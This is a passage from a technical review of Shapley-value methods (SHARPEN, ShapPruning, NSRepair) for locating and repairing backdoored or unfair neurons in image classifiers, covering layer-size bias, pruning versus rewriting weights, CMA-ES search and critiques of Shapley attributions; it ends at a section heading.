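Sun and colleagues give the size of their images but not of their layers, so these figures apply only if they used the standard design. The problem would be worse if their "final two" layers include the output layer, which has just ten neurons in a ten-class network. When the scores explain one class, that class's output neuron gets all of $D$ and the other nine get nothing. The layer's score is then $|D|/10$, about 410 times the minimum for a layer of 4,096 neurons, regardless of how the two networks differ.

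The choice of conv5_1 and conv5_2 over conv5_3 is better evidence, since all three layers have the same number of activations. For CIFAR-10, the bias may even be reversed. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the maps in the fifth block shrink to 2 by 2 and a layer with 512 filters has only 2,048 activations. If the network's fully connected layers still have 4,096 neurons, the bias favors the convolutional layer.

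Anyone using the method should therefore check the layer sizes first. Replacing the average with a total removes the direct effect of width, but still gives higher scores to layers whose changes cancel out. Another option is to treat each filter as one unit. *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (2019) does this with conductance, adding up the scores of all the activations in a filter's map. But with filters as units, conv5_1 has 512 units instead of 100,352, and an average over units would favour it over the fully connected layer by eight to one.

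A fairer test compares each layer with itself on two sets of inputs. The mean absolute score, a common summary that *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses to score blocks of layers, works well for this because the layer's width stays the same. A repairer could run SHARPEN's comparison once on triggered images and once on the same images without the trigger, using other benign images as the baseline. Suppose the fully connected layer scores 0.0030 with the trigger and 0.0025 without it, while conv5_1 scores 0.0003 and 0.0001. The trigger raises the fully connected layer's score by a fifth and triples conv5_1's, so conv5_1 is the better suspect even though its score with the trigger is ten times lower.

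The total can differ from layer to layer in networks with skip connections, such as the ResNet18 that Sun and colleagues also repaired. A layer's rank therefore also depends on how much of the signal bypasses it.

### Gaining influence and losing it

SHARPEN ranks neurons by the size of the change in their scores and ignores its direction. A neuron that has started to push the network towards the attacker's class can therefore rank the same as one that has stopped doing so. The invented figures below are for three neurons in the last hidden layer, where a neuron's Deep SHAP score exactly equals the amount the class score would fall if the neuron returned to its baseline activation.

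| Neuron | Score in the clean network | Score in the faulty network | Change | Effect of removing it on the attacker's class | Effect of restoring its earlier contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| R | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

SHARPEN would rank Q first, but removing Q barely weakens the attack, and restoring its earlier contribution would strengthen it. Ranking by signed change puts P and R ahead of Q, which is the right order for undoing what the poisoned training did. For deleting neurons, the score in the faulty network is the better guide. R's score there is zero, because R used to count against the attacker's class and now does nothing. SHARPEN's search can give a neuron entirely new weights, so changing Q might still help repair the network, but Q's scores before and after the poisoning give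 no reason to blame it for the attack.

The case study may contain an example in channel 42 of conv5_1, which Sun and colleagues identify as anomalous. Their heatmaps of the channel's scores show high scores on the main object in the photograph in the clean network, and a much weaker response in the attacked network. The researchers see this as qualitative support for their method, but they do not state which class the heatmaps explain. If it is the attacker's class, channel 42 resembles Q and probably does not carry the backdoor. If it is the true class, the weaker response could be part of how the attack works, since the attacker's class wins more easily when the true class has less support.

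Keeping the sign also lets the difference be read as a Shapley value. Shapley values are additive, so subtracting a neuron's exact value in the clean network from its exact value in the faulty one gives its Shapley value for a game whose payoff is the faulty network's output minus the clean network's. Taking the absolute difference loses this interpretation.

The sign of a score change is more useful with several images. SHARPEN's algorithm takes one triggered input, and a neuron may react to something in that image other than the trigger. Suppose one neuron's score changes by +0.9, −0.8, +0.7 and −0.8 on four triggered images, while another's changes by +0.5, +0.4, +0.5 and +0.6. The first neuron looks more suspicious on the first image alone, and it still does if we average the absolute changes, which gives 0.8 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second. The signed changes average zero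 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second, because the second responds consistently to the trigger, the one thing all four images share.

The 2019 robustness study averages the conductance of each filter's map over all the images that the network correctly assigns to a class, and separately over those it wrongly assigns to that class. A repairer could likewise average over the triggered images that fool the network separately from those that do not.

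### How many neurons to take

Sun and colleagues tested different values of K on a VGG13 trained on CIFAR-10, with the same type of backdoor as in the VGG16 case study. They scored each repair by the percentage change in accuracy minus the percentage change in attack success, so higher is better. The score peaked at K = 20 and then declined. They argue that selecting too few neurons leaves out some that the repair needs, while selecting too many leads to unnecessary changes and makes the search harder. K had little effect on the running time, because most of that time is spent running the network to test each candidate repair.

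The top 30 neurons include the top 20, and the search can leave the other ten unchanged, so an ideal search could never do worse by its own objective with 30 than with 20. The decline must therefore come from the search coping less well with more weights, or from repairs that fit the images used for the search too closely. It doesn't show that about 20 neurons per layer carry the backdoor. A different search method might have a different best K, and so might the VGG16, which this test did not include.

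A fixed K also selects a different share of each layer. Twenty neurons are about 0.5% of a fully connected layer with 4,096 neurons, while twenty filters are about 4% of a convolutional layer with 512. In the VGG16 case study, Sun and colleagues list the top ten activations of conv5_1 by channel, row and column. Each filter's map has 196 positions, so all of the top 20 in such a list could come from the same filter. They also describe ranking channels by the mean of the difference map. This avoids duplicates, but a filter that reacts strongly in one corner could rank high by its peak and low by its mean. A repair changes the filter at every position, so adding up the signed changes over the whole map is the more suitable choice.

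In the last hidden layer, the repairer can use the neurons' scores to work out how many neurons to remove. Suppose the output being explained is the margin, which is the attacker's class score minus the true class's score. If the attacker's class wins by 9 to 4, the margin is 5, and she has to remove neurons whose scores add up to more than 5. If the highest scores are 3, 1.5 and 1, she needs to remove all three neurons for that image. She can repeat this for other triggered images to see how many neurons most of them require. In earlier layers the sum is only a rough guide, because the effect of removing one neuron can depend on which others remain.

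## Removing or rewriting the located neurons

A repairer with a list of suspect neurons can either remove them or give them new weights. Suppose one of the suspects computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u + 3t)$$

where $u$ measures how much part of the image looks like a wheel, and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Removing the neuron stops it from passing on the trigger, but the network also loses a wheel detector. Changing the weight of 3 to 0 takes away only the response to the trigger.

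Rewriting a neuron can do everything that removing it can, because a neuron whose weights and bias are all zero outputs nothing. Finding the right values is difficult because it requires images that show what else the neuron does. For example, a neuron might have one weight for the trigger and another for wheels. If none of the repairer's clean images contains a wheel, setting both weights to zero looks as good as setting only the trigger's weight to zero.

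### Pruning about 1% of the neurons

In ShapPruning, Guan and colleagues remove neurons from the top of their Shapley ranking and track how far attack success falls. They then fine-tune the network by training the remaining weights a little further on whatever clean images the defender has. In their main experiments, the defender has one image per class, so only ten for CIFAR-10.

In 2021, this worked very well against existing attacks. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 99.57% to 0.06%, while accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 85.63%. The table shows this and four other cases, with accuracy first and attack success second. Neural Cleanse, one of the two older defences in the table, trains the network to ignore a reconstructed trigger.

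| Images and attack | Before | Fine Pruning | Neural Cleanse | ShapPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, coloured square | 86.05 / 99.57 | 35.39 / 10.19 | 78.98 / 46.32 | 85.63 / 0.06 |
| Traffic signs, warped image | 98.21 / 98.10 | 37.90 / 10.82 | 97.92 / 97.11 | 97.54 / 0.93 |
| Faces, pair of glasses | 98.39 / 100.00 | 90.70 / 0.05 | 98.49 / 64.34 | 95.94 / 0.60 |
| Traffic signs, square, ResNet-18 | 95.17 / 100.00 | 17.03 / 0.79 | 90.44 / 43.10 | 92.25 / 0.48 |
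| Faces, square, ResNet-34 | 98.37 / 99.98 | 97.93 / 0.19 | 98.65 / 0.25 | 98.49 / 0.07 |

Fine Pruning often stopped the attack by wrecking the network, and Neural Cleanse often kept the network accurate but left much of the attack in place. ShapPruning avoided both problems. Its accuracy loss was under one percentage point in seven of the ten cases that Guan and colleagues tested, and the largest loss was 2.9 points, on the ResNet-18. (Fine Pruning's CIFAR-10 figures need some caution, because the paper gives exactly the same pair for CIFAR-100 in another experiment.)

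Having so few images put the older defences at a disadvantage. Neural Cleanse normally uses about 10% of the training data, and in the last row of the table it did about as well as ShapPruning. Guan and colleagues also tested Fine Pruning and ShapPruning with up to 300 images per class. ShapPruning still did better, but the extra images improved it only a little, so its advantage matters most to a defender who has very few images.

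Neural Cleanse was faster on traffic signs, at just under 12 minutes on one graphics card compared with about 21 for ShapPruning.

### Sparing the neurons that accuracy needs

When Guan and colleagues have no real images, they combine their separate scores for attack success and accuracy in a "mixture mode", which prunes only neurons in both the top $k$ for attack success and the bottom $l$ for accuracy.

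In a network of 5,000 neurons, with $k = 50$ and $l = 500$, the rule removes a neuron that ranks 3rd for the attack and 4,900th for accuracy. It keeps one that ranks 2nd for the attack and 40th for accuracy, even though removing that neuron would probably weaken the attack more. The rule therefore works only if enough of the backdoor depends on neurons that contribute little to accuracy.

Repair using images recovered from the network itself worked in the three cases tested. On CIFAR-100, attack success fell from 99.98% to 0.89% and accuracy from 62.08% to 59.51%. On traffic signs, with a different attack, attack success fell from 92.06% to 0.14% and accuracy by less than one percentage point. These repairs included fine-tuning on the recovered images, so the results don't show what pruning achieves by itself.

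*Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* gives better evidence on this because it prunes without fine-tuning. Its defender labels her images with the network's own predictions, so any poisoned image that her detector misses is labeled with the attacker's class. Fine-tuning on such an image would teach the network the backdoor again.

The selection rule is the same as in the mixture mode, except that the accuracy score does not depend on the sign of a neuron's effects. Removing about 1% of the neurons was usually enough. Across seven attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 88.2% to 2.3%, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.7%.

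The accuracy loss was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where average accuracy across four attacks fell from 53.0% to 49.9%. The researchers think that the network had fewer spare neurons for this task, and that fine-tuning on clean images could restore the lost accuracy.

An ablation tested whether the defence needed Shapley values to choose neurons. When it instead chose neurons by how strongly they responded to the detected images, the average success rate across five attacks was 21.8%, compared with 2.2% using Shapley values. The simpler ranking worked just as well against an attack that warps the image, but an attack that adds a small patch still succeeded 51.5% of the time. Ranking by response can select neurons that respond strongly to a poisoned image but have little influence on the answer.

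### Searching for new weights

SHARPEN keeps the suspect neurons and looks for changes to their weights. It uses the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES), a search method that tries out random changes and learns from the ones that work. If $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for each weight in the search, the procedure is:

1. Start from no change, with the average $m$ of the search set to 0.
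2. Draw a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, $\delta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 C)$. The step size $\sigma$ controls how far they spread, and the covariance matrix $C$ controls which weights tend to change together.
3. Apply each candidate to the network and measure how good the repair is.
4. Rank the candidates. Move $m$ towards the best ones, and adjust $\sigma$ and $C$ so that the next group resembles them.
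5. Repeat until the budget of measurements runs out, and keep the best candidate found.

The search uses only the ranking, so the measure of quality can be a count with no useful gradient, such as the number of triggered images that the network still misclassifies.

The matrix $C$ matters when weights have to change together. Suppose a neuron's first input is 1 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones, and its second input is always 1. Changing the two weights by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ changes the neuron's sum by $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ on clean images and by $3\delta_1 + \delta_2$ on triggered ones. A repair that lowers the sum by 4 on triggered images and leaves it unchanged on clean ones needs $\delta_1 = -2$ and $\delta_2 = 2$.

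Neither change works alone, because lowering the first weight also lowers the sum on clean images, and raising the second strengthens the response to the trigger. However, the better candidates in each group tend to combine them. CMA-ES records this in $C$ as a negative covariance, which makes later candidates more likely to do the same.

For twenty neurons with 4,096 inputs each, $C$ would need about 3.4 billion distinct entries, or 27 gigabytes at the usual precision. The search on VGG16 took 169 seconds, so it probably adjusted far fewer numbers or tracked only some of the pairs.

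### What the search tries to minimise

SHARPEN gives every candidate a single score, and lower is better:

$$D(\delta) = w_{\text{pro}}\frac{L_{\text{pro}}(\delta)}{L_{\text{pro}}(0)} + w_{\text{acc}}L_{\text{acc}}(\delta) + w_{\text{act}}\frac{L_{\text{act}}(\delta)}{L_{\text{act}}(0)} + w_{\text{reg}}\|\delta\|^2$$

$L_{\text{pro}}$ measures the fault and is divided by its starting value, so that term begins at 1. $L_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean inputs, or zero if accuracy does not fall, so it gives no reward for improvement. The last term, the sum of the squared weight changes, favours small repairs.

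$L_{\text{act}}$ is the mean squared distance between the repaired network's activations on violating inputs and the original network's activations on benign ones. If the two sets show the same photographs with and without the trigger, a distance of zero means that the trigger no longer affects those activations. If the photographs are unrelated, the term also penalises ordinary differences, such as those between a truck and a dog.

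For backdoors, Sun and colleagues make $L_{\text{pro}}$ a mixture of attack success, weighted 5, and clean accuracy, weighted 40. Accuracy therefore counts twice, and here the search does gain from raising it. The other weights are 20 for $w_{\text{acc}}$, 1 for $w_{\text{act}}$ and 0.001 for $w_{\text{reg}}$. Changing them one at a time on a single backdoored VGG13 showed that these defaults were at or near the best values, though other networks and faults may need different ones.

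### SHARPEN's backdoor repairs

Sun and colleagues tested three attacks. BadNets adds a patch of pixels, Blend blends in a watermark, and WaNet slightly warps the whole image. They used 1,000 test images for the repair and measured the result on the rest.

The paper reports relative changes, which can be misleading. On VGG16 with the Blend attack, the success rate started at 99.82% and fell by 86.94% of that value, so about 13% of the attacks still worked. The following table gives the percentages before and after each of the nine repairs.

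| Network | Attack | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 97.3 → 0.9 | 86.1 → 85.6 |
| | Blend | 98.8 → 1.9 | 86.2 → 85.5 |
| | WaNet | 94.5 → 1.0 | 85.6 → 84.4 |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | BadNets | 99.4 → 0.1 | 86.9 → 93.0 |
| | Blend | 99.9 → 0.0 | 86.1 → 86.5 |
| | WaNet | 92.8 → 0.0 | 87.9 → 93.7 |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | BadNets | 94.6 → 0.2 | 90.7 → 80.4 |
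| | Blend | 99.8 → 13.0 | 88.2 → 85.9 |
| | WaNet | 84.3 → 9.3 | 87.5 → 85.7 |

The repairs of VGG13 are about as good as ShapPruning's on CIFAR-10. On ResNet18, accuracy rose, but the search may only have recovered part of the accuracy the network had lost in its ten extra epochs of training.

VGG16 is the largest of the three networks and gave the weakest results. With BadNets, the repair almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by ten points. The attacker's class is one of ten, so if the classes are about equally common, a repair that only stopped the network from ever choosing that class would produce nearly the same figures, with attack success at zero and accuracy down by about ten points. The accuracy on that class alone would show whether this happened. Repairs can also leave accuracy uneven across classes or make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, according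 to the abstract for another repair system, INNER, in the programme of the software-testing conference ISSTA (2024).

The ten-point loss is also hard to reconcile with the objective. With $w_{\text{acc}} = 20$, it raises the objective by $20 \times 0.102$, or about 2.05. If $w_{\text{pro}}$ were 1, the terms for the fault and for activations would start at 1 each and could fall by at most 2 in total, so the unrepaired network should have scored better. Perhaps Sun and colleagues used other objective weights for VGG16. Or the repair may have overfitted the images used in the search, so that accuracy held up on those and fell on the rest.

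### How it compares with other methods

Sun and colleagues compare methods by the same score they used to choose K, the change in accuracy minus the change in the fault. SHARPEN has the highest average for each of the three networks:

| Network | SHARPEN | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 97.8 | 93.2 (APRNN) |
| ResNet18 | 104.6 | 94.0 (INNER) |
| VGG16 | 86.6 | 83.1 (APRNN) |

APRNN finds new weights by linear programming and guarantees the result on the inputs it repairs. INNER's score on ResNet18 depends on a reported accuracy gain of 19.86% against BadNets, which must be a mistake because it would put accuracy at 104%. A lower gain would only widen SHARPEN's lead, but the 10.56-point margin that the paper highlights means little.

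Other methods beat SHARPEN in some cases. APRNN did better against Blend on VGG13, and CARE, which is based on causal analysis, did better against WaNet. On VGG16, SAU, a specialised defence that trains the network to unlearn adversarial examples, did better against both BadNets and WaNet. But SAU left about two-thirds of the Blend attacks working, and CARE barely changed any of the three backdoors in VGG16. SHARPEN's advantage is that it never failed this badly. Its leads of 3 to 5 points on the two VGG networks are less convincing, because the search is random and the tables give only one figure per case, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

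SHARPEN was also the fastest on average, taking 80 seconds to locate and repair a backdoor, compared with 486 for INNER and 650 for APRNN. IR, which adjusts neurons by gradient descent, was faster on VGG13, taking 12 seconds to SHARPEN's 32, but it reduced accuracy far more. SHARPEN's times don't include any time needed to train the clean reference model.

### Adversarial weakness and unfairness

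In the adversarial experiments, attack success fell from 80% to 4% on VGG13 and from 70% to 0.1% on ResNet18, while accuracy fell by about half a point on both networks. SHARPEN's average score was 96.9, ahead of CARE's 91.1. However, Sun and colleagues made the test images by attacking the original network. As with Ghorbani and Zou's pruned filters, the result doesn't measure how well the repaired network would resist new images made to attack it.

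The researchers used SHARPEN to repair unfair networks that predict income and creditworthiness. It reduced unfairness, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, by 78% on average, with a relative accuracy loss of 1.84%. The 78% figure somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because when two groups' approval rates are close, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between them. A 78% fall in the divergence therefore means that the gap shrank by only about half.

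The runner-up, IDNN, fixes the outputs of suspect neurons at constant values, which is similar to pruning. It reduced unfairness by 68% and lost 3.97% of accuracy, although it did better than SHARPEN on gender in the income data. Comparing these two methods is the closest the paper comes to testing removal against rewriting, but the comparison is imperfect because they also choose neurons differently.

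Using the same neurons, Sun and colleagues also replaced CMA-ES with RACOS, a search that samples from a shrinking box. This reduced unfairness by 87% and accuracy by 3.02%. They prefer CMA-ES for its balance between fairness and accuracy, but RACOS does better on their own score, 84.4 to 76.2. The better choice depends on how much accuracy matters relative to fairness.

### Keeping several repairs instead of one

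In NSRepair, Du and colleagues treat the defect and the network's performance as separate objectives and search for repairs that no other repair beats on both. Combining the objectives into a single score would fix the trade-off between them before the search begins.

The results for BadNets on VGG16 show how this works. One repair dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

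| Method | Attack success | Accuracy | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 13.2% | 95.7% | none |
| APRNN | 11.1% | 90.6% | none |
| SHARPEN | 0.2% | 80.4% | none |
| INNER | 13.8% | 87.0% | SAU, APRNN |
| IR | 10.6% | 55.9% | SHARPEN |

If only these two measures matter, there is no reason to choose INNER or IR here. The other three form a Pareto front, so the choice among them depends on the use. A security team might accept SHARPEN's loss of accuracy, while SAU might suit a photo-sorting app.

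No weighted sum of the two percentages would rank APRNN first. It beats SHARPEN only if a point of accuracy counts for more than about 1.08 points of attack success, but SAU beats APRNN whenever it counts for more than 0.4. Yet APRNN is the right choice for someone who must keep attack success below 12% and wants the highest accuracy possible. A search that minimises one weighted score can miss such repairs, whatever the weights.

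NSRepair uses a multi-objective genetic algorithm to find the front. Such algorithms keep a population of candidate repairs and measure each one on every objective. They favour candidates that no other dominates, and usually also those that differ most from the rest, so that the population doesn't converge on one compromise. They create new candidates by combining two existing ones, for example by taking the changes to some neurons from one repair and the remaining changes from the other, and by making small random alterations. After many rounds, the repairer has a set of trade-offs to choose from.

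NSRepair uses the Shapley values to determine where to do this search. Du and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits, clothing, faces and traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10, and report that the same framework repaired a wide range of defects.

### When to remove and when to rewrite

The experiments don't show which intervention is better, because Sun and colleagues did not include ShapPruning among their baselines. A simple test would be to take the neurons that SHARPEN selects, prune them in one copy of the network, rewrite them in another, and give both copies the same images.

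Until someone does this, the choice depends mainly on which images and models the repairer has. With ten clean images and no trigger, pruning is the realistic option, since Guan and colleagues showed that it can work under those conditions. A search over many weights needs more images, because with only ten it can easily find changes that suit those images and harm everything else. SHARPEN's backdoor procedure also needs triggered images and a clean reference model. A repairer without the reference model could still rank neurons by sampled Shapley values and pass those neurons to CMA-ES, because the search doesn't use the reference model.

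Pruning suits neurons that only contribute to the fault or that do active harm. The filters with the most negative scores in Ghorbani and Zou's face classifier were harmful, since removing them raised accuracy on the balanced faces. Rewriting makes more sense when the neurons also do useful work. In a credit network, a neuron that responds to length of employment may help predict repayment but also disadvantage younger applicants. Deleting it would remove both effects, while giving it a smaller weight might keep most of its predictive value. Rewriting also makes more sense in networks with little spare capacity.

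If the repairer has enough data either to prune or to search for new weights, she can prune first, because pruning is easy to undo and quickly shows how much the network's accuracy depends on the suspected neurons. If accuracy falls too far, she can restore the neurons and search for new weights instead. With 1,000 labelled images, she should also try retraining the whole network, given SAU's results on VGG16. To compare the repaired networks fairly, she needs clean and triggered images that she has not used for scoring, searching or fine-tuning, and she should measure accuracy separately for each class, including the attacker's target class.

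## When the scores mislead

Even an exact Shapley value, free of Deep SHAP's approximation errors and SHARPEN's bias towards narrow layers, can misrepresent what a neuron does. Most published criticism of Shapley scores concerns input features, such as pixels or a loan applicant's income. Only some of it applies to neurons, partly because a repairer can switch a neuron off permanently, whereas people always run a loan model with the applicant's income.

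### Credit split among interchangeable neurons

Suppose a backdoor depends on five neurons. Any one of A, B, C and D is enough to supply 0.7 of the attack success rate, and E supplies the other 0.3. Whatever order the neurons are added in, the first of the four raises the rate by 0.7 and the other three add nothing. Each is the first of the four in a quarter of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.7/4 = 0.175. E always adds 0.3, so it ranks first, even though the other four together supply more of the success rate.

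| Neurons removed, in order of rank | Attack success rate left |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| E | 0.7 |
| E, A | 0.7 |
| E, A, B | 0.7 |
| E, A, B, C | 0.7 |
| E, A, B, C, D | 0 |

A repairer who removes neurons in ranked order sees the first removal help and the next three seem to do nothing, so she might well stop there. Scoring each neuron by switching it off alone is no better, since E gets 0.3 and the others get 0. Discarding late contributions, as ShapPruning does, doesn't help either. With a threshold of 0.2, the rate stays too high until all five neurons are off, so there is nothing to discard. The problem gets worse with more interchangeable neurons. Twenty of them would score only 0.035 each, and many less important neurons could outrank them.

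One remedy is to switch off all the suspects together and then switch each back on alone. Any one of A to D brings the rate back to 0.7, while E brings it back only to 0.3. If the rate stays high with all the suspects off, the list is missing a spare.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding an exact copy of one input feature to a model can change the other features' scores, even though the model's predictions stay the same. The same happens with neurons. If an attack needs both neurons T and M, each scores 1/2. If another neuron can replace M, T's score rises to 2/3, and M and its replacement get 1/6 each.

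In this case the split helps the repairer, because T now ranks first and removing T alone ends the attack. Kumar and colleagues object to dividing credit in such cases. They give the example of a beetle whose wings grow long only at certain temperatures and only if it has one of two mutations. They argue that people would call the temperature the cause, rather than divide the credit among all three. But a repairer needs only the ranking, which puts the temperature first. Spares become a problem for the repairer when every part of the mechanism has one.

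Another part of their argument does not apply to switching neurons off or to Deep SHAP. Some versions of SHAP estimate missing features from the known ones, so a feature can get credit merely for being correlated with one the model uses. Neither of these methods gives a neuron credit just for being active at the same time as an important one.

### States the network never meets

Filling in missing features without regard to the known ones, rather than estimating them from the known ones, creates impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a data set in which the third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third produces a combination that never appeared in the training data. The model's output for that combination is more or less arbitrary but still counts towards the scores.

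Networks with many neurons off are artificial in the same way. Let B be a backdoor neuron, and treat all the neurons that recognise ordinary objects as one player, G. With both off, the network has no information about the image and gives the same answer every time. The Shapley values depend on what that answer happens to be:

| | Broken network answers with another class | Broken network answers with the attacker's class |
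|---|---|---|
| Attack success with B and G on | 1 | 1 |
| With only B on | 1 | 1 |
| With only G on | 0 | 0 |
| With both off | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of B | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of G | 0 | −1/2 |

Removing B from the working network ends the attack in both cases, but B's score is only half as large in the second. This is because a broken network that always answers "airplane" has a perfect attack success rate if "airplane" is the attacker's class. The scores in the second case also add up to zero, as if there were no backdoor.

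The criticism is weaker for neurons than for features, because pruning also creates an artificial state. Someone planning to remove five neurons needs to know how the network behaves with five off, not with half of them off. Marques-Silva and Huang suggest in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that Shapley scores mislead partly because the average includes sets of features that it should leave out. For neurons, the sets to leave out would be those that leave the network broken.

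Stopping each order early leaves many of them out, but the stopping rule should depend on clean accuracy. In the second column of the table, attack success stays at 1 if G is switched off first, so a rule based on attack success would let the order continue, while a rule based on clean accuracy would stop it. If the repairer also discards the contributions she has not measured, B gets its full score of 1.

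Deep SHAP has a milder version of the problem because the game it approximates mixes activations from two images. Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest that choosing baselines from a similar group could reduce the number of unrealistic mixtures. The same photograph without the trigger is about as similar as a baseline can be. Most activations hardly differ between the two images, so a mixture stays close to a state that a real image would produce.

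An attacker could also exploit artificial states. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that a SHAP sampling method generates. The resulting scores make the models look fair. Someone who plants a backdoor also controls the training, so they could in principle train the network to behave misleadingly when many of its neurons are off.

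### Removing a neuron and adjusting it

A Shapley value compares a neuron that is on with one that is off, but a repair may change its activation only slightly. Suppose a single neuron's activation $h$ is 0 on the baseline and 1 on a triggered image. Three networks use it differently to compute the score for the attacker's class:

| Score for the attacker's class | Shapley value | Effect of lowering $h$ to 0 | Effect of lowering $h$ to 0.9 |
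|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| $\min(2h, 1)$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $\min(3h, 2-h)$ | 1 | −1 | +0.1 |

The Shapley value correctly predicts the effect of removal in all three networks. It gives no information about the effect of the small change, which weakens the attack in the first network, leaves it unchanged in the second and strengthens it in the third.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers every method whose scores add up to the output's difference from the baseline and which, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, scores each feature by its own function alone. SHAP has both properties. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide which of two ways the model responds to small changes in that feature. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting one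 response when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model responds the other way, both in the worst case over all models. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

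The theorem applies only when the baseline lies outside the range of small changes being considered. Pruning moves a neuron to its baseline, so the theorem doesn't apply there, although spare neurons can still make the score misleading. The theorem is more relevant to SHARPEN, which adjusts weights. It also requires a model that can be nonlinear where needed, so it doesn't cover neurons in the last hidden layer, whose activations determine the class score linearly.

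A worst case over all possible models may not describe a trained network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to it would have much effect. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all cases. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to guessing on images. The image results probably matter least here, since each feature was a single pixel, while a filter affects a whole map of activations.

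Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about models that multiply their features. If the features are independent and average zero, and the model outputs their product, every feature gets the same score. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Equal scores are right for pruning, since setting either value to zero makes the product zero, but they don't show which value to adjust. Adding 0.1 to the larger value raises the product by 0.01, while adding it to the smaller one raises the product by 1.

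Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then measuring the model directly. In their example, the output never changes by more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether 5% changes to ten features can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 random trials detect this with over 90% probability and no false alarms. For one feature, their formula requires five trials. A repairer can therefore test small adjustments to each suspect with few trials, but to find spares she needs to test combinations, and the number of trials rises quickly as the combinations get larger.

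### High scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

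In a July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, gave counts for all 65,536 functions of four such inputs:

| Problem | Share of functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% |

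These shares make the problem look more common than it is for individual predictions. Each function has 16 possible inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for only 0.16% of all pairs of function and input. The first row also depends on accepting this definition of relevance. If a function outputs 1 whenever any of its four features is 1, and only the fourth is 1, then the fourth guarantees the output and the other three are irrelevant. But the other three have negative scores because each zero made an output of 1 less likely, which seems a reasonable thing to measure, though it differs from relevance.

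It is harder to dismiss the problem when a relevant feature scores zero, because the same thing can happen to a neuron. Suppose two neurons affect attack success as follows:

| Neurons on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 |
| Only A | 0.5 |
| Only B | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

A's Shapley value is 0 because A raises the rate by 0.4 when B is off and lowers it by 0.4 when B is on. B's value is 0.4 because B adds 0.8 when A is off and nothing when A is on. A repairer who trusts these scores removes B, which doesn't change the rate, and ignores A, whose removal would raise the rate to 0.9. Averaging the absolute values of A's contributions, as the test-time defence does for accuracy, would give A a score of 0.4 instead of 0.

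Marques-Silva argues that the mistake lies in dividing up the model's average output, not in Shapley's theory. He and his colleagues propose setting $V(S)$ to 1 if the values of the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. The results are still Shapley values, and none of the problems in his table can occur. However, the correction would not help with spares. If each of four neurons guarantees the attacker's class on its own, each still gets a quarter of the credit.

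Checking such a guarantee for every possible input is unrealistic for a complex model, so Marques-Silva's prototype, nuSHAP, uses a sample. A set of features passes if no example in the sample has the same values for those features but a different prediction. He compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven data sets, using a measure that is 1 when the top features match in order and 0 when the two lists share none. The average was 0.84 for a small iris data set, below 0.25 for five of the others, and 0 for handwritten digits.

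He concludes that SHAP's results are very poor, but the comparison shows only that the two methods disagree. A repairer would also have to change the test to apply nuSHAP to neurons, because two images hardly ever give a neuron exactly the same non-zero activation, so almost any active neuron would pass the test on its own. His framework allows conditions such as "activation above 2", which would avoid this, but the scores would then depend on the chosen thresholds.

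### Randomising the weights

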